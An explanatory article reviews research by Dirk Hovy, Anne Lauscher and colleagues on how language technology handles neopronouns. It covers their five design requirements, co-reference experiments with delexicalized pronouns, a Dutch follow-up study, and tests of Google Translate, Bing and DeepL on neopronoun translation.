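# Dirk Hovy and Anne Lauscher on pronouns, neopronouns and identity-inclusive language technology

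## What are neopronouns, and why did Hovy and Lauscher ask language technology to handle them?

Third-person pronouns refer to someone or something the speaker is talking about, such as *she* in "she left early". For a single person, English has two gendered sets, he/him and she/her, and one established gender-neutral pronoun, singular *they*. Neopronouns are newly created sets, such as xe/xem/xyr, that are not widely established but that some people ask others to use for them. Many of these people are non-binary, meaning their gender is not simply male or female.

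Dirk Hovy and Anne Lauscher work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate and produce human language. Hovy is at Bocconi University in Milan. Lauscher was a postdoctoral researcher there and is now a professor at the University of Hamburg. They wrote two papers on pronouns with the linguist Archie Crowley of the University of South Carolina. Another linguist, Ehm Hjorth Miltersen, who had earlier studied one large family of neopronouns, joined them for the second. In *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022), Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy argued that English pronouns are turning from a short fixed list into an open set, and set out five requirements for systems that handle them. In the second paper, published in 2023, they and Miltersen tested three commercial translation services.

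### Five forms and a word class

An English pronoun set has five forms. In the set xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself, these are the nominative, for the subject ("xe laughed"); the accusative, for the object ("I called xem"); the dependent possessive, which needs a noun after it ("xyr coat"); the independent possessive, which stands alone ("the coat is xyrs"); and the reflexive ("xe hurt xemself"). Software may need any of these forms to write about a person, and it has to recognise them in the text it reads. Recognising them matters most in co-reference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "Alex lost xyr keys, so xe called a friend", a system has to link both *xyr* and *xe* to Alex.

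Linguists usually put pronouns in a closed class, alongside prepositions and articles. Conrod (2020) explains in *Pronouns and Gender in Language* that such a class typically admits no coinages, borrowings or productive word-building. Nouns form an open class, which gains members all the time. On the traditional view, an engineer can list the English pronouns once and never update the list. Lauscher and colleagues think a fixed list is no longer adequate, because some people now make pronouns much as everyone makes nouns.

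### The range of sets in use

Their overview of English usage draws heavily on wikis and social media, since for several of the newer types they could find no academic description at all. These are some of the sets they give:

| Type | Nominative | Accusative | Dependent possessive | Independent possessive | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | she | her | her | hers | herself |
| Gender-neutral | they | them | their | theirs | themself |
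| Traditional neopronoun | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| Nounself | vam | vamp | vamps | vamps | vampself |
| Numberself | 0 | 0 | 0s | 0s | 0self |
| Nameself | John | John | Johns | Johns | Johnself |

Despite the name, some traditional neopronouns are decades old. *Thon* dates back to 1858 and *ey* to 1975, according to the Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey that a volunteer runs for people who don't fit solely into the category of man or woman.

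Nounself pronouns are much more recent. Miltersen (2016), in *Nounself pronouns*, traced the earliest known use to late 2013 on the blogging site Tumblr and described how people build them. They take a word, usually a noun, keep it whole or shorten it, and add endings that imitate established pronouns, often *-r* or *-m* for the object and *-r* or *-s* for the possessives. *Fae*, an old form of "fairy", gives fae/faer/faer/faers/faerself. *Bird* has produced both bird/bird/birds/birdself and bi/bir/birs/birself. Emojiself pronouns use an emoji instead of a noun, and people intend them only for writing.

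A person may also use several sets of pronouns, or none. Lauscher and colleagues describe genderfluid people whose pronouns change over time, performers with separate stage pronouns, and people who want "mirrored" pronouns, meaning that each speaker refers to them with the speaker's own set. Some people alternate between sets within one sentence. Others keep an auxiliary set for situations where their main one is impractical, such as speech when the main pronoun is an emoji. People who use no pronouns often ask others to repeat their name instead.

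The 2022 paper's subtitle includes the phrase "beyond gender", and its authors call their aim identity-inclusive NLP, meaning technology that respects how people express their identity, including but not limited to gender. One reason for looking beyond gender is that pronouns can carry other information. In Arabana-Wangkangurru, an Australian language, the choice of pronoun depends on whether the person belongs to the same social or ritual group. The other reason is that otherkin, people who do not entirely identify as human, may choose nounself pronouns that match their identity, such as vam/vamp. Miltersen analysed questionnaires from 134 people, 83 of whom identified as otherkin, three of them with some doubt. But 130 of the 134 also identified as transgender in a broad sense, so in this sample other identities mostly added to gender identity and did not replace it.

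### Looking for neopronouns on Reddit

To check that such forms occur in ordinary online conversation, Lauscher and colleagues searched 127,445,911 lines of Reddit text from 2010 to 2021. Because the list of pronouns is open-ended, they searched for the reflexive ending that nearly all the sets share, *-self* or *-selves*. They removed familiar words such as *yourself* and *ourselves*, along with common expressions such as *do-it-yourself*. That left 9,075 distinct matches, with 74,768 mentions in total.

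*Themself* accounted for a third of those mentions, appearing 24,697 times, but it is a form of singular *they*, not a neopronoun. *Xemself* appeared 24 times, and the great majority of matched words, including *peachself*, appeared once.

The totals are a poor measure of how common neopronouns are. The researchers left in false positives such as *non-self*, a concept in Buddhist philosophy, and in an earlier draft Lauscher and colleagues also mention *tomyself*, which is missing a space. Some hits were mockery, including one from a poster who offered bun/buns/bunself and added that it was a joke. One *meowself* came from somebody complaining about a video game in the voice of a cat. Other hits were clearly sincere, including a post by someone who had asked how to ease a person's distress and who used *ze* and *zirself* throughout. The search also missed every writer who used *xe* or *xem*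 but never needed a reflexive. It does show that the forms exist outside specialist wikis, which was all the researchers wanted from it.

### The case for adapting

The argument starts from the claim that pronouns express identity. Miltersen's respondents described using pronouns to explore who they were as well as to tell others. Not everyone feels this connection. *The communicative functions of third-person singular pronouns*, a survey-based chapter, reports that cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth) and transgender people think quite differently about how pronouns relate to identity. This difference doesn't refute the claim, which only needs to hold for people who ask for a particular set of pronouns.

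Another reason is the harm of misgendering, which means referring to someone with words, including pronouns, that do not match their gender identity. Conrod analyses misgendering through politeness theory, which holds that people have a social need to keep up a consistent and well-regarded image of themselves. In this account, the wrong pronoun damages that image, whether or not the speaker intends it. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025) found that 11% of transgender and non-binary young people whose pronouns others respected had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17% of those whose pronouns others did not respect. This is only an association, since young people whose families respect their pronouns probably get other kinds of support too. The comparison also covers all pronouns, not neopronouns in particular.

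In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) asked 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI whether software could do harm of this kind. For each of three tasks (co-reference resolution, machine translation and the tagging of names), more than 84% could think of undesirable outcomes, and they rated the harms of translation as the most severe. One example was a program that ranks people by how often a body of text mentions them, and undercounts anyone whose pronoun is *xe*. Another was a tenant who uses *they* and has to sign an automated lease that fills in *he* or *she*. The sample was tiny, and all but two of the respondents were white. The questions were about what could happen, so the answers do not measure how often these harms occur.

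Dev and colleagues had firmer evidence that the technology of the time failed to handle neopronouns. In the English Wikipedia of March 2021 they counted over 15 million uses of *he*, 4.8 million of *she* and about 4,500 of *xe*, most of which referred to an organisation named Xe. They then asked BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to fill the blank in pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment. ___ was feeling sick", where the possessive in the first sentence shows which pronoun is correct. BERT's top choice was right 86% of the time for *he*, 79% for *she*, 52% for *they*, and never for *xe* or *ze*. It was almost bound to miss the last two because neither was in its vocabulary, a list of words built into the software.

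Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, found the same pattern in three languages. They took 384 Swedish sentence pairs, translated them into English and Danish, and measured perplexity, which is higher the less a model expects a text. With the gendered version set at 1 in each language, the results were:

| Language | Established gender-neutral pronoun | Neopronoun |
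|---|---|---|
| English | *they*: 1.49 | *xe*: 2.37 |
| Danish | singular *de*: 1.21 | *høn*: 3.35 |
| Swedish | *hen*: 1.80 | not tested |

On an English co-reference test, an off-the-shelf system linked *he* and *she* to the right person about 43% of the time, *they* 28% of the time and *xe* never. The system was weak even with familiar pronouns. The failures occurred where a system has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, but when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing the pronouns mostly lowered accuracy no more than swapping punctuation marks did. BERT and its contemporaries are now old, so these results explain the timing of the 2022 paper but are not a guide to current systems.

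Lauscher and colleagues therefore conclude that their field should adapt, though they admit it is unclear which of the new forms will survive the coming decades. Waiting to find out could affect the outcome, because, as Brandl and colleagues suggest, software that handles a new pronoun badly may hold back its spread. Dev and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which systems trained on text without non-binary people help to produce more such text. Both are plausible conjectures, but neither group measured the effect, so the case for acting early rests mainly on the harm to people who use these pronouns today.

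### Rarity, burden and the closed class

Neopronouns are rare, and an engineer might reasonably ask why they deserve the effort. The Conversation's *College students are increasingly identifying beyond she and he* reports that among US college applicants who went by something other than just *she* or *he*, nearly 97% listed *they* as one of their sets, and just 19 students used only neopronouns. Neopronouns were more popular among the much more select group who answered the 2025 Gender Census. Of its 43,096 respondents, 75.0% were happy with *they*, 8.8% with *xe*, and 32.9% with at least one neopronoun. But these people chose to take part, most were 30 or younger, and the question asked them to imagine a world in which every pronoun was easy to learn and universally accepted. Their answers show which pronouns they would like and can't be used to estimate neopronoun use in the general population.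 The census also shows no clear upward trend, since *xe* stood at 9.7% in 2016.

The most useful figure for this dispute may be that only 8.9% of the census respondents did not want *they*, *he* or *she* at all, a group that includes people who go by *it* or by their name alone. A system that fell back on *they* would therefore be acceptable to most of the people in the survey, though not to all of them. But the case for inclusion never depended on large numbers. People expect a program to copy a rare surname correctly once someone has typed it in, even though they don't expect it to know every surname in advance, and a single mechanism handles all of them.

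Other critics worry about the burden on speakers. In the readers' comments under Language Log's *Pronouns, gender, number* (2021), one commenter writes that using friends' neopronouns isn't hard in practice. Another replies that it is like remembering names, which some people find very difficult, and suggests *they* as a possible default. Brandl and colleagues cite a Swedish eye-tracking study that found no evidence that readers have more trouble with *hen* than with gendered pronouns. This is encouraging, but *hen* is a single word that Swedes have had years to get used to. In English, Callaway's doctoral dissertation (2022) found that singular *they* was as easy to process as *he* or *she*, but neopronouns were harder both to process and to produce. Participants who knew more non-binary people and their pronouns produced gender-neutral forms more accurately, but did not process them any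 more easily.

The burden is real for humans, and many neopronoun users seem to allow for it. Of Miltersen's 134 respondents, 127 had a second set of pronouns for people who can't or won't use the first. The burden only partly carries over to software, since a program can easily store a pronoun's five forms. People still have to read the program's sentences, but they would have to do the same if a considerate human had written them.

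The linguistic claim is the most open to challenge. Conrod notes that several linguists take English speakers' resistance to coinages such as *ze* and *hir* as a sign that pronouns are a closed class. The big recent change in English has extended the use of an existing pronoun rather than added a new one. People have used *they* for an unspecified "someone" since at least the 15th century, and many now also accept it for a named individual, as in "James is great at laundry, but they never wash their dishes". When Conrod asked people to rate such sentences, older participants rated *they* with a proper name lower than younger ones did, but age made no such difference for *he* or *she*. That pattern looks like a language change in progress.

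Pronouns are not a closed class in every language. Thai has at least 30, and its speakers also use kinship terms, job titles and personal names as pronouns. Miltersen (2020) cites linguists who treat pronouns as a borderline case between grammatical words and words with content of their own. Neither point shows that English as a whole has changed. The better evidence comes from the communities that use neopronouns. Of the 78 pronoun sets in Miltersen's data, 34 occurred only once. Gender Census respondents typed in 2,259 different sets in 2025, and more than three quarters of those appeared only once. Pronouns do behave like an open class among these speakers, but not, or not yet, among English speakers generally. Lauscher and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write in their conclusion that pronouns "seem to function closer to an open class". The narrower claim is enough for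 someone building software, because people from these communities will use any system that serves the public, and no list drawn up beforehand can contain all their pronouns.

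## How did the 2022 paper say systems should treat pronouns?

Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy set out five requirements, which they call desiderata and number D1 to D5:

- D1: A system should not assume anyone's identity or pronouns. Most people called John use *he*, but a program that meets the name should not conclude that this John is a man or uses *he*.
- D2: It should handle existing neopronouns as well as the established sets, so *xe* should work in a staff profile just as *she* does.
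- D3: It should accept new pronouns at any time, including a nounself set that somebody coins tomorrow.
- D4: It should allow for several, alternating and changing sets. A genderfluid person may go by *she* in one message and *they* in the next, or by both in one sentence.
- D5: It should let people define their own pronouns. A chatbot could ask its users and store the answers, for example. This only applies to systems that interact with people, and many NLP models never do.

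D1 is the most demanding, because names are useful evidence. In "John told Mary that he was late", most readers automatically link *he* to John. D1 could mean only that a system must not treat that guess as certain, or, more strictly, that it may not use the name as a clue at all and has to rely on the rest of the text. The method that Lauscher and colleagues later tested follows the stricter reading.

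### Asking the people concerned

A draft from February 2022 already contained the five requirements, but no survey. Lauscher and colleagues based the requirements on their own experience and expertise and on informal conversations with people who use gender-neutral pronouns, and promised to check them properly later. D5 also changed slightly. In the draft, a system should offer a way "to set up individuals' sets of pronouns", while the published wording makes it clear that individuals define the sets themselves.

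The survey drew 149 people to a pre-study in spring 2022 and 44 to the main phase that summer. The researchers recruited through queer networks, including Queer in AI, a committee on LGBTQ+ issues in linguistics, and Transgender Network Switzerland. After removing everyone under 18, they analysed 39 responses, mostly from people who identify as non-binary. Participants were unpaid and could skip any question. They rated each requirement from 1 ("I don't agree") to 5 ("I absolutely agree"), and the order of the requirements varied between versions of the survey. Another part covered machine translation.

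Lauscher and colleagues published the ratings as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Requirement | Mean rating | Rated it 4 or 5 | Rated it 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: no assumptions | 4.38 | 36 | 3 |
| D2: existing sets and neopronouns | 4.62 | 36 | 1 |
| D3: new pronouns at any time | 4.38 | 33 | 1 |
| D4: several or changing sets | 4.46 | 35 | 3 |
| D5: people define their own | 4.62 | 36 | 1 |

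The order of the five means little, since the highest and lowest differ by just nine rating points across all 39 people. The overall level of agreement is more informative because it makes it unlikely that the three academics seriously misjudged what non-binary people want from software, especially as the larger pre-study showed the same trends.

But the respondents selected themselves. People who belong to queer networks and will answer an unpaid survey about pronouns probably care about the subject more than most, so their average ratings can't be taken to represent non-binary people in general, let alone all users of the software. They also rated the requirements without weighing any drawbacks. Someone who fully agrees with D1 might feel differently if following it made a system less accurate. The survey supports the goals, but it can't show how much accuracy to give up for them or which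 technique to use.

### Four ways to handle a pronoun

Lauscher and colleagues compared four general approaches with their requirements:

| Approach | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic statistical modelling | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bucketing | no | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Delexicalization | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Post-hoc handling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

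In classic statistical modelling, a model learns about a pronoun, like any other word, from the words that tend to appear near it. It therefore picks up the link between John and *he*, which breaks D1, and learns little about words it rarely sees. Dev and colleagues had shown how little it can learn about such words with GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers, with related words close together. The nearest neighbours of *he* included *his*, *man* and *himself*, while those of *xe* were *xa*, *gtx*, *xf*, *tl* and *py*. The approach has even less data for new neopronouns, and it offers no obvious place to record which pronouns a particular person wants.

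Bucketing sorts pronouns into a few fixed classes, such as male, female and "other". Any neopronoun, old or new, can go into "other", so the approach meets D2 and D3. It still makes assumptions about identity, and Lauscher and colleagues expect discrimination because the "other" class would have far fewer examples to learn from. Dev and colleagues had objected to sorting gender itself like this, arguing that fixed units would always marginalise somebody. Lauscher and colleagues do not explain the question mark under D4. Presumably the difficulty is that a person who alternates between *she* and *xe* would keep moving from one class to another.

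Delexicalization replaces every pronoun with a general tag, so the model can't learn anything from the particular word, such as an association between John and *he*. The model handles new, rare and alternating pronouns in the same way. Delexicalization fails D5 because it can't store a person's choice of pronouns.

Post-hoc handling is based on advice for human conversation. Several LGBTQIA+ guides recommend starting with a generic pronoun such as *they* and switching once the other person says which pronouns they use. Developers could make software do the same by giving a finished model some extra training on artificial sentences, like the exercises on websites where people practise unfamiliar pronouns. Alternatively, the system could swap in the right forms at the time of use.

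Its perfect score seems too high. Calling someone *they* until they object is also an assumption, though a safer one than *he* or *she*, and some respondents to the Gender Census did not want *they*. Extra training can cover only the pronouns that developers include, so on its own it does not clearly meet D3, whereas swapping in forms that the person has supplied does.

### What it costs to ignore the word

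One objection to delexicalization is that it discards useful information carried by pronouns, so systems will make more mistakes. Lauscher and colleagues measured the loss in performance on co-reference resolution, where it should be easy to see. They used the English part of OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of news, telephone conversations, blogs, newsgroup posts and broadcasts in which annotators have marked the expressions that refer to the same thing.

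They replaced 98,677 pronouns with two tags from a standard scheme for labelling parts of speech. As Santorini (1990) explains in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*, PRP covers personal pronouns of every person and case, along with reflexives such as *herself* and independent possessives such as *hers*. PRP$ covers the dependent possessives, such as *my*, *her*, *its* and *their*. Take this sentence:

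> I told the twins that she had lost their keys.

After replacement it becomes:

> PRP told the twins that PRP had lost PRP$ keys.

In the original, *she* can't be the speaker or the twins, and *their* probably refers to the twins. In the second version, the person who lost the keys could be the speaker, and the keys could belong to anyone. The tags remove person and number as well as gender. They also remove a distinction that has nothing to do with identity. "Anna blamed herself" and "Anna blamed her" both become "Anna blamed PRP", although *herself* must refer to Anna and *her* must refer to someone else.

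The system, which Vladimir Dobrovolskii had described in *Word-Level Coreference Resolution* (2021), ran on RoBERTa-large, a language model of BERT's generation. For each word, the system shortlists other words that might refer to the same thing, scores them, and picks the one with the highest score. If every score is negative, it makes no link. It then finds where each full expression begins and ends.

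Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Co-reference researchers usually calculate it in three ways, which compare links, individual mentions and whole groups of mentions, and then take the average. These were the averages:

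| Training text | Test text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 79.2 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| Original | Tags | 61.0 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| Tags | Tags | 75.7 | 77.1 | 76.4 |

The score fell by 21.2 points when only the test text contained tags. Lauscher and colleagues take this as proof that the model relied heavily on the pronouns it had seen in training. That is probably right, but some of the drop may have occurred because the tags don't look like English pronouns. When the training text also contained tags, the drop was 4.2 points, a result the researchers call highly encouraging.

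They also describe the set-up as pessimistic, because they replaced *I* and *you* along with the third-person pronouns, and treating *xe* fairly doesn't require hiding *I* from a system. A version that kept person, number and reflexives might well lose less performance.

In another respect the test was too easy, because it contained no neopronouns. The 4.2 points measure the loss from ignoring the form of familiar pronouns, and we can't tell from them how well the system would handle *xe*. Lauscher and colleagues reason that the model represents neopronouns in the same way as any other pronoun, but this is only true once a program has recognised the neopronoun and replaced it with a tag. Recognising *she* is trivial, but in "Sam was late because star missed the bus", the program has to work out that *star* is a pronoun and not a noun. With nameself pronouns, it has to do the same for a name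 such as *John*. Even with delexicalization, the program that assigns the tags still has to deal with an open-ended list of pronouns.

### A Dutch test with real pronouns

In *Transforming Dutch*, van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) trained a model on tags and then tested it on real pronouns, a combination missing from the original experiment. They used the same kind of co-reference system on a different language model, with a million-word Dutch corpus. They tested *hen* and *die*, gender-neutral pronouns that non-binary people in the Netherlands have increasingly adopted since a community vote in 2016. Each version of the test documents used one set of pronouns throughout. They replaced names with codes and made gendered nouns such as *mother* neutral, so that only the pronouns differed between versions.

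They also introduced a simpler measure, the pronoun score. It is the percentage of third-person singular pronouns for which the system finds at least one correct earlier mention of the same person. In the table, the second and third rows show the original model after some extra training:

| Training | *hij* (he) | *zij* (she) | *hen* | *die* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 88.4 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
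| Extra training on tags | 89.3 | 88.8 | 72.9 | 57.2 |
| Extra training on text with *hen* and *die* | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.6 |

Delexicalization did not improve the score for *die* and slightly lowered the score for *hen*. Training from scratch on the tags raised *die* to 61.9 but lowered *hen* to 71.6 and *hij* to 76.5. Training the model on examples of the new pronouns closed the gap almost completely.

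Van Boven and colleagues argue that the 2022 design did not imitate real use, because real text contains pronouns rather than tags. The criticism is partly fair, but a developer could run every incoming text through a tagger first, so that the system would receive tags in use just as it had in training. The Dutch experiment shows that developers can't train on tags and then leave the tagger out. It provides little evidence about the full procedure, which would depend on a tagger that nobody has tested in this role. Van Boven and colleagues do cite one hopeful result from Björklund and Devinney's work on Swedish, where including *hen* in 2% of the training sentences was enough for a tagger to handle it as well as the gendered pronouns. That helps with D2, but not with pronouns coined after the tagger is trained.

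D3 was hard for every method. On six previously unseen Dutch neopronouns, the original model scored 46.7, the better of the two delexicalized models 49.6, and the model with extra training on *hen* and *die* 53.4. Scores varied widely between pronouns. Before any extra training, *zhij*, a blend of the words for "he" and "she", scored 84.6, while *zem* scored only 35.7. Models seem to do much better on a new pronoun if it looks like an existing one, so they may work poorly for people who use nounself or emojiself pronouns.

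However, the average score rose from 49.7 to 67.3 with three training documents containing the particular neopronoun, and to 84.5 with fifteen. The failure of classic modelling on D2 therefore looks like a shortage of examples that developers can fix by adding a few documents for each pronoun. Van Boven and colleagues made their documents by swapping pronouns in existing text about men and women, so the scores might be lower on text written by or about non-binary people.

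Their results are another reason to be cautious about the 4.2-point loss in English. The Dutch model's overall F1 was only 2.2 points lower for *hen* than for *hij*, but its pronoun score was 12.5 points lower. Overall F1 also counts the names and nouns that the system links correctly, so it can stay high even when the system gets many pronouns wrong. The two experiments used different F1 measures and different languages, so one loss can't be converted into the other. A pronoun score for the 2022 experiment would have shown more directly how much delexicalization hurts performance on pronouns.

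### Systems that write

A co-reference system only has to interpret text, so it can replace *xyr* with a tag, link the tag to Alex, and return the answer with the original text unchanged. A chatbot or translation program has to produce pronouns, and "PRP lost PRP$ keys" is not usable output. Delexicalization alone is therefore not enough for these systems, however well it handles input, and its failure on D5 matters much more for them than for co-reference resolution.

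Delexicalization could still be combined with post-hoc handling if a program wrote with placeholders and then filled them from a record of each person's pronouns. The two tags from the experiment would be too coarse for this. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), a study of how language models handle non-binary people's pronouns, includes test items that begin with a declaration that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself. The model must then complete sentences such as "Could you lend it to ___?", where the answer is *xem*. The PRP tag would cover four of those five forms, so the placeholder would have to specify the grammatical role. It would also have to specify the person, in case the text mentions more than one.

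Swapping pronouns in a finished text is difficult. To turn "they are late because they lost their keys" into "xe is late because xe lost xyr keys", a program has to change the verb as well as the pronouns. If Alex's parents appear in the same paragraph, it also has to identify which *they* refers to Alex, which again requires co-reference resolution. Developers can't assume that a model will get even the generic first step right. *ProText* (2026), a test of misgendering in long texts, has no category for neopronouns, partly because models already made so many errors with *they*. Lauscher and colleagues rated post-hoc handling best of the four approaches based on argument alone, without running an experiment on it.

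In *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*, Jacobs and Grobol (2025) develop the idea of a record for each person. They want a system that accepts new pronouns, allows a person to mix several, and adapts quickly when someone's pronouns change, ideally after a single example. These requirements are close to D3 and D4. Their model attaches probabilities for different pronouns directly to each individual, without inferring them from appearance or other characteristics. It starts with a speaker's general expectations and adjusts them as the speaker hears how people refer to that individual.

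The model adjusts more slowly when its expectations are firmer. In a simplified example, a speaker's expectation of *they* for Alex carries the weight of nine past observations, and the speaker then hears *xe* once. The probability of *xe* becomes one in ten. If the expectation had carried the weight of one observation, the probability would be one in two. Jacobs and Grobol want this variation because they are also modelling people, some of whom adapt slowly or refuse to. A product that follows D5 shouldn't reproduce it, since stating their pronouns once should be enough for a user, whatever the program expected before. Jacobs and Grobol have outlined the model but not tested it.

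## What did commercial translation services do with neopronouns, and what would users prefer?

A translation program can fail when it reads a pronoun in one language or when it writes one in another. In *What about em?* (2023), Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues tested how three popular services handled English neopronouns and asked people likely to be affected what the services should do.

### Testing Google Translate, Bing and DeepL

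The researchers prepared 20 sentence templates with gaps for pronouns, four for each of the five grammatical forms. They based half on WinoMT, a collection of sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs, which other researchers had built to test translation programs for gender bias. They wrote the other half themselves, using the names Olivia and Liam, as in "Olivia lost the game, so ___ was sad".

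They filled the gaps with eight pronoun sets: *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey*, the nounself pronoun *vam*, an emoji and the number 0. This gave 164 sentences, including four extra because they tried both *themselves* and *themself*. Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL translated them all into Danish, French, German and Italian. Google and Bing also translated them into Farsi, which DeepL did not cover, for a total of 2,296 translations.

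Farsi pronouns do not mark gender, so a translation into Farsi should not misgender anyone. Italian and Farsi speakers can often leave out the subject pronoun, as in Italian *vado*, "I go".

A native speaker of each language judged whether each translation was grammatical and whether it kept the meaning of the English, first ignoring the pronoun and then considering it. They also recorded whether the service had translated the pronoun, copied it unchanged or omitted it. None of these treatments is automatically a mistake, since some people may want *xe* to stay *xe* in German.

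For German and Italian, a second person judged a sample of 50 translations. Agreement between the two judges was 0.73 for German and 0.69 for Italian, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The Danish and French results each depend on one judge, so differences between languages may partly reflect how strict the judges were. Comparisons between pronouns within a language are safer.

### Damage to the whole sentence

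These were the largest drops for any type of pronoun, compared with *he* and *she* and averaged over all the languages and services:

| Judgement | Largest drop |
|---|---|
| The translation is grammatical | 16 points |
| It keeps the meaning, ignoring the pronoun | 13 points |
| It keeps the meaning, including the pronoun | 47 points |

The 13-point drop is the least expected, because it means that an unfamiliar pronoun could spoil the translation of unrelated parts of the sentence. The worst case was Farsi, where 79% of translations kept the rest of the meaning when the English pronoun was *he* or *she*, but only 45% did with *vam*. Averaged over the languages, emojiself pronouns caused the largest drops in the first two rows, perhaps because an emoji is unusual in the middle of a clause. But even with the familiar pronoun *they*, only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

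What the services did with the pronoun itself depended heavily on its type:

| English pronoun | Usual treatment | When the result was an existing singular pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| *he*, *she* | translated (89%) | roughly balanced between genders |
| *they* | translated (90%) | 65% neutral |
| *xe*, *ey* | copied (about 58%) | 56% gendered |
| *vam* | copied (about 58%) | often gendered |
| emoji | copied (68%) | 73% gendered |
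| 0 | copied (74%) | often gendered |

The percentages in the last column leave out Farsi and every sentence in which the service copied or omitted the pronoun, so they don't show that the services misgendered most people who use neopronouns. The services translated *xe* and *ey* only about 40% of the time, so a gendered pronoun appeared in at most about a quarter of the sentences with those pronouns. The maximum for emojis is similar. The figure for *they* also does not count translations that turned one person into several.

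### How "eir ring" became an "Eir-Ring"

One of the German translations shows how a service could avoid misgendering and still get the meaning wrong. The English sentence was "Olivia found eir ring", in which *eir* is the dependent possessive of *ey*. The ring therefore belongs to someone who uses *ey*, presumably Olivia. The translation was:

> Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring.

This means "Olivia found an Eir ring", as if Eir were a brand or a type of ring. If the English had used *her* instead of *eir*, a correct translation would have been "Olivia fand ihren Ring". The stem *ihr-* identifies the owner, and the ending *-en* agrees with *Ring*, a masculine noun and the object of the verb. German has no standard possessive for *ey* that could take such an ending. The translation capitalized *eir*, as German does with nouns and names, and joined it to *Ring* with a hyphen to make a compound noun,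 which then needed the article *einen*.

The result reads as normal German, but it no longer indicates whose ring it is. Errors like this help explain why meaning suffered so much more than grammar once the judges took the pronoun into account.

Other translations had different errors. "So vam was happy" was translated with a capitalised *Vam*, which looks like another person's name. *Eirs* became *Eurren*, which is not a German word. A sentence with an emoji gained the pronoun *Sie*, the polite form of "you". In a sentence about an attendant giving a guard flowers, *them* became *ihm*, "him".

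### From Danish into English

German and Italian have no established gender-neutral pronoun to translate into, which may explain the services' poor results in those languages. Lauscher and colleagues also ran a smaller test without this problem. They translated their templates into Danish, filled them with *han* ("he"), *hun* ("she") or the gender-neutral *hen* to make 48 sentences, and had the three services translate these into English.

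Translations were about equally grammatical for all three pronouns (75% for *han* and *hun*, 71% for *hen*). But *hen* became *he* in about 72% of cases and never became *they*, the obvious English equivalent. If the sentences were split equally among the three pronouns, there were only 48 translations of *hen*, so the 72% is rough. The absence of *they* is harder to attribute to chance.

A later study, *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), found a similar preference for men in translations from languages whose pronouns do not mark gender, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. In its sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. The study's overall accuracy scores are less informative about inclusive translation because its reference answers use *one* instead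 of *they* as the neutral pronoun.

### Was the test fair?

The services received each sentence alone, with nothing to show that *vam* was a pronoun. A human translator who had never seen the word might also read "so vam was happy" as being about someone called Vam. An introductory sentence giving Liam's pronouns could have made a large difference. *GRUFF* (2026) reports that language models produced no neopronouns in German without such a cue but could reproduce them once the text had supplied one.

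This objection is strongest for *vam*, emojis and numbers. It is weaker for *xe* and *ey*, which people had used for decades, and it does not excuse the treatment of *they* and *hen* at all.

The test also used only one or two sets of each type, and the Dutch co-reference experiment showed how much results can vary between neopronouns, so the results for *vam* can't be assumed to hold for every nounself pronoun. The researchers ran Google Translate through a spreadsheet and noticed that its website sometimes gave different translations, so the exact percentages may not match what most users saw. These limitations don't undermine the main finding that the services couldn't reliably handle unfamiliar pronouns.

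### What people wanted instead

The survey that had asked people to rate the five requirements also asked how a translation program should treat their own or their friends' pronouns. The 2023 paper gives the number of participants as 49 in its introduction and 44 in its results. The second figure is the one to use, since it matches the 2022 paper's account of the same survey. Participants could choose more than one of these options, or add their own:

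- avoid pronouns in the translation
- copy the original pronoun
- translate it into a pronoun that people commonly associate with the same identity, if there is one
- list several pronouns that go with different identities

Translating was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus, and many people liked solutions that avoid gender. One participant said that "different people are potentially going to have different desires". German, English and Danish made up 85% of the native languages participants mentioned, so the survey is weak evidence of what speakers of other languages would prefer.

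Some participants gave only a gendered pronoun in their native language, such as German *er* ("he"), but used *they* in English. Translating *they* as *er* may be correct for them but would misgender someone else. Even a better model could not determine which case applies from the English sentence alone, because the sentence is identical in both.

The participants also translated some examples themselves. German speakers found at least four ways to render "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy":

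| Method | German | Literal meaning of the second part |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the name | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, also war Liam glücklich. | so Liam was happy |
| Leave out the pronoun | Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh. | and was therefore glad |
| Use a general noun | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, deshalb war die Person glücklich. | so the person was happy |
| Use a neopronoun | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, deswegen freut dey sich. | so *dey* is pleased |

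The first three need no new words, so they are good candidates for a default. But they don't suit every text, because repeating a name soon becomes clumsy, and leaving out the pronoun works only when both parts of the sentence have the same subject. *Dey* keeps the structure of the original, but many readers won't know it. As Chagas López, Hilß and Müller explain in *Neural machine translation and a queer perspective on gender bias*, it derives from English *they* and is one of several German neopronouns, along with *xier* and *sier*.

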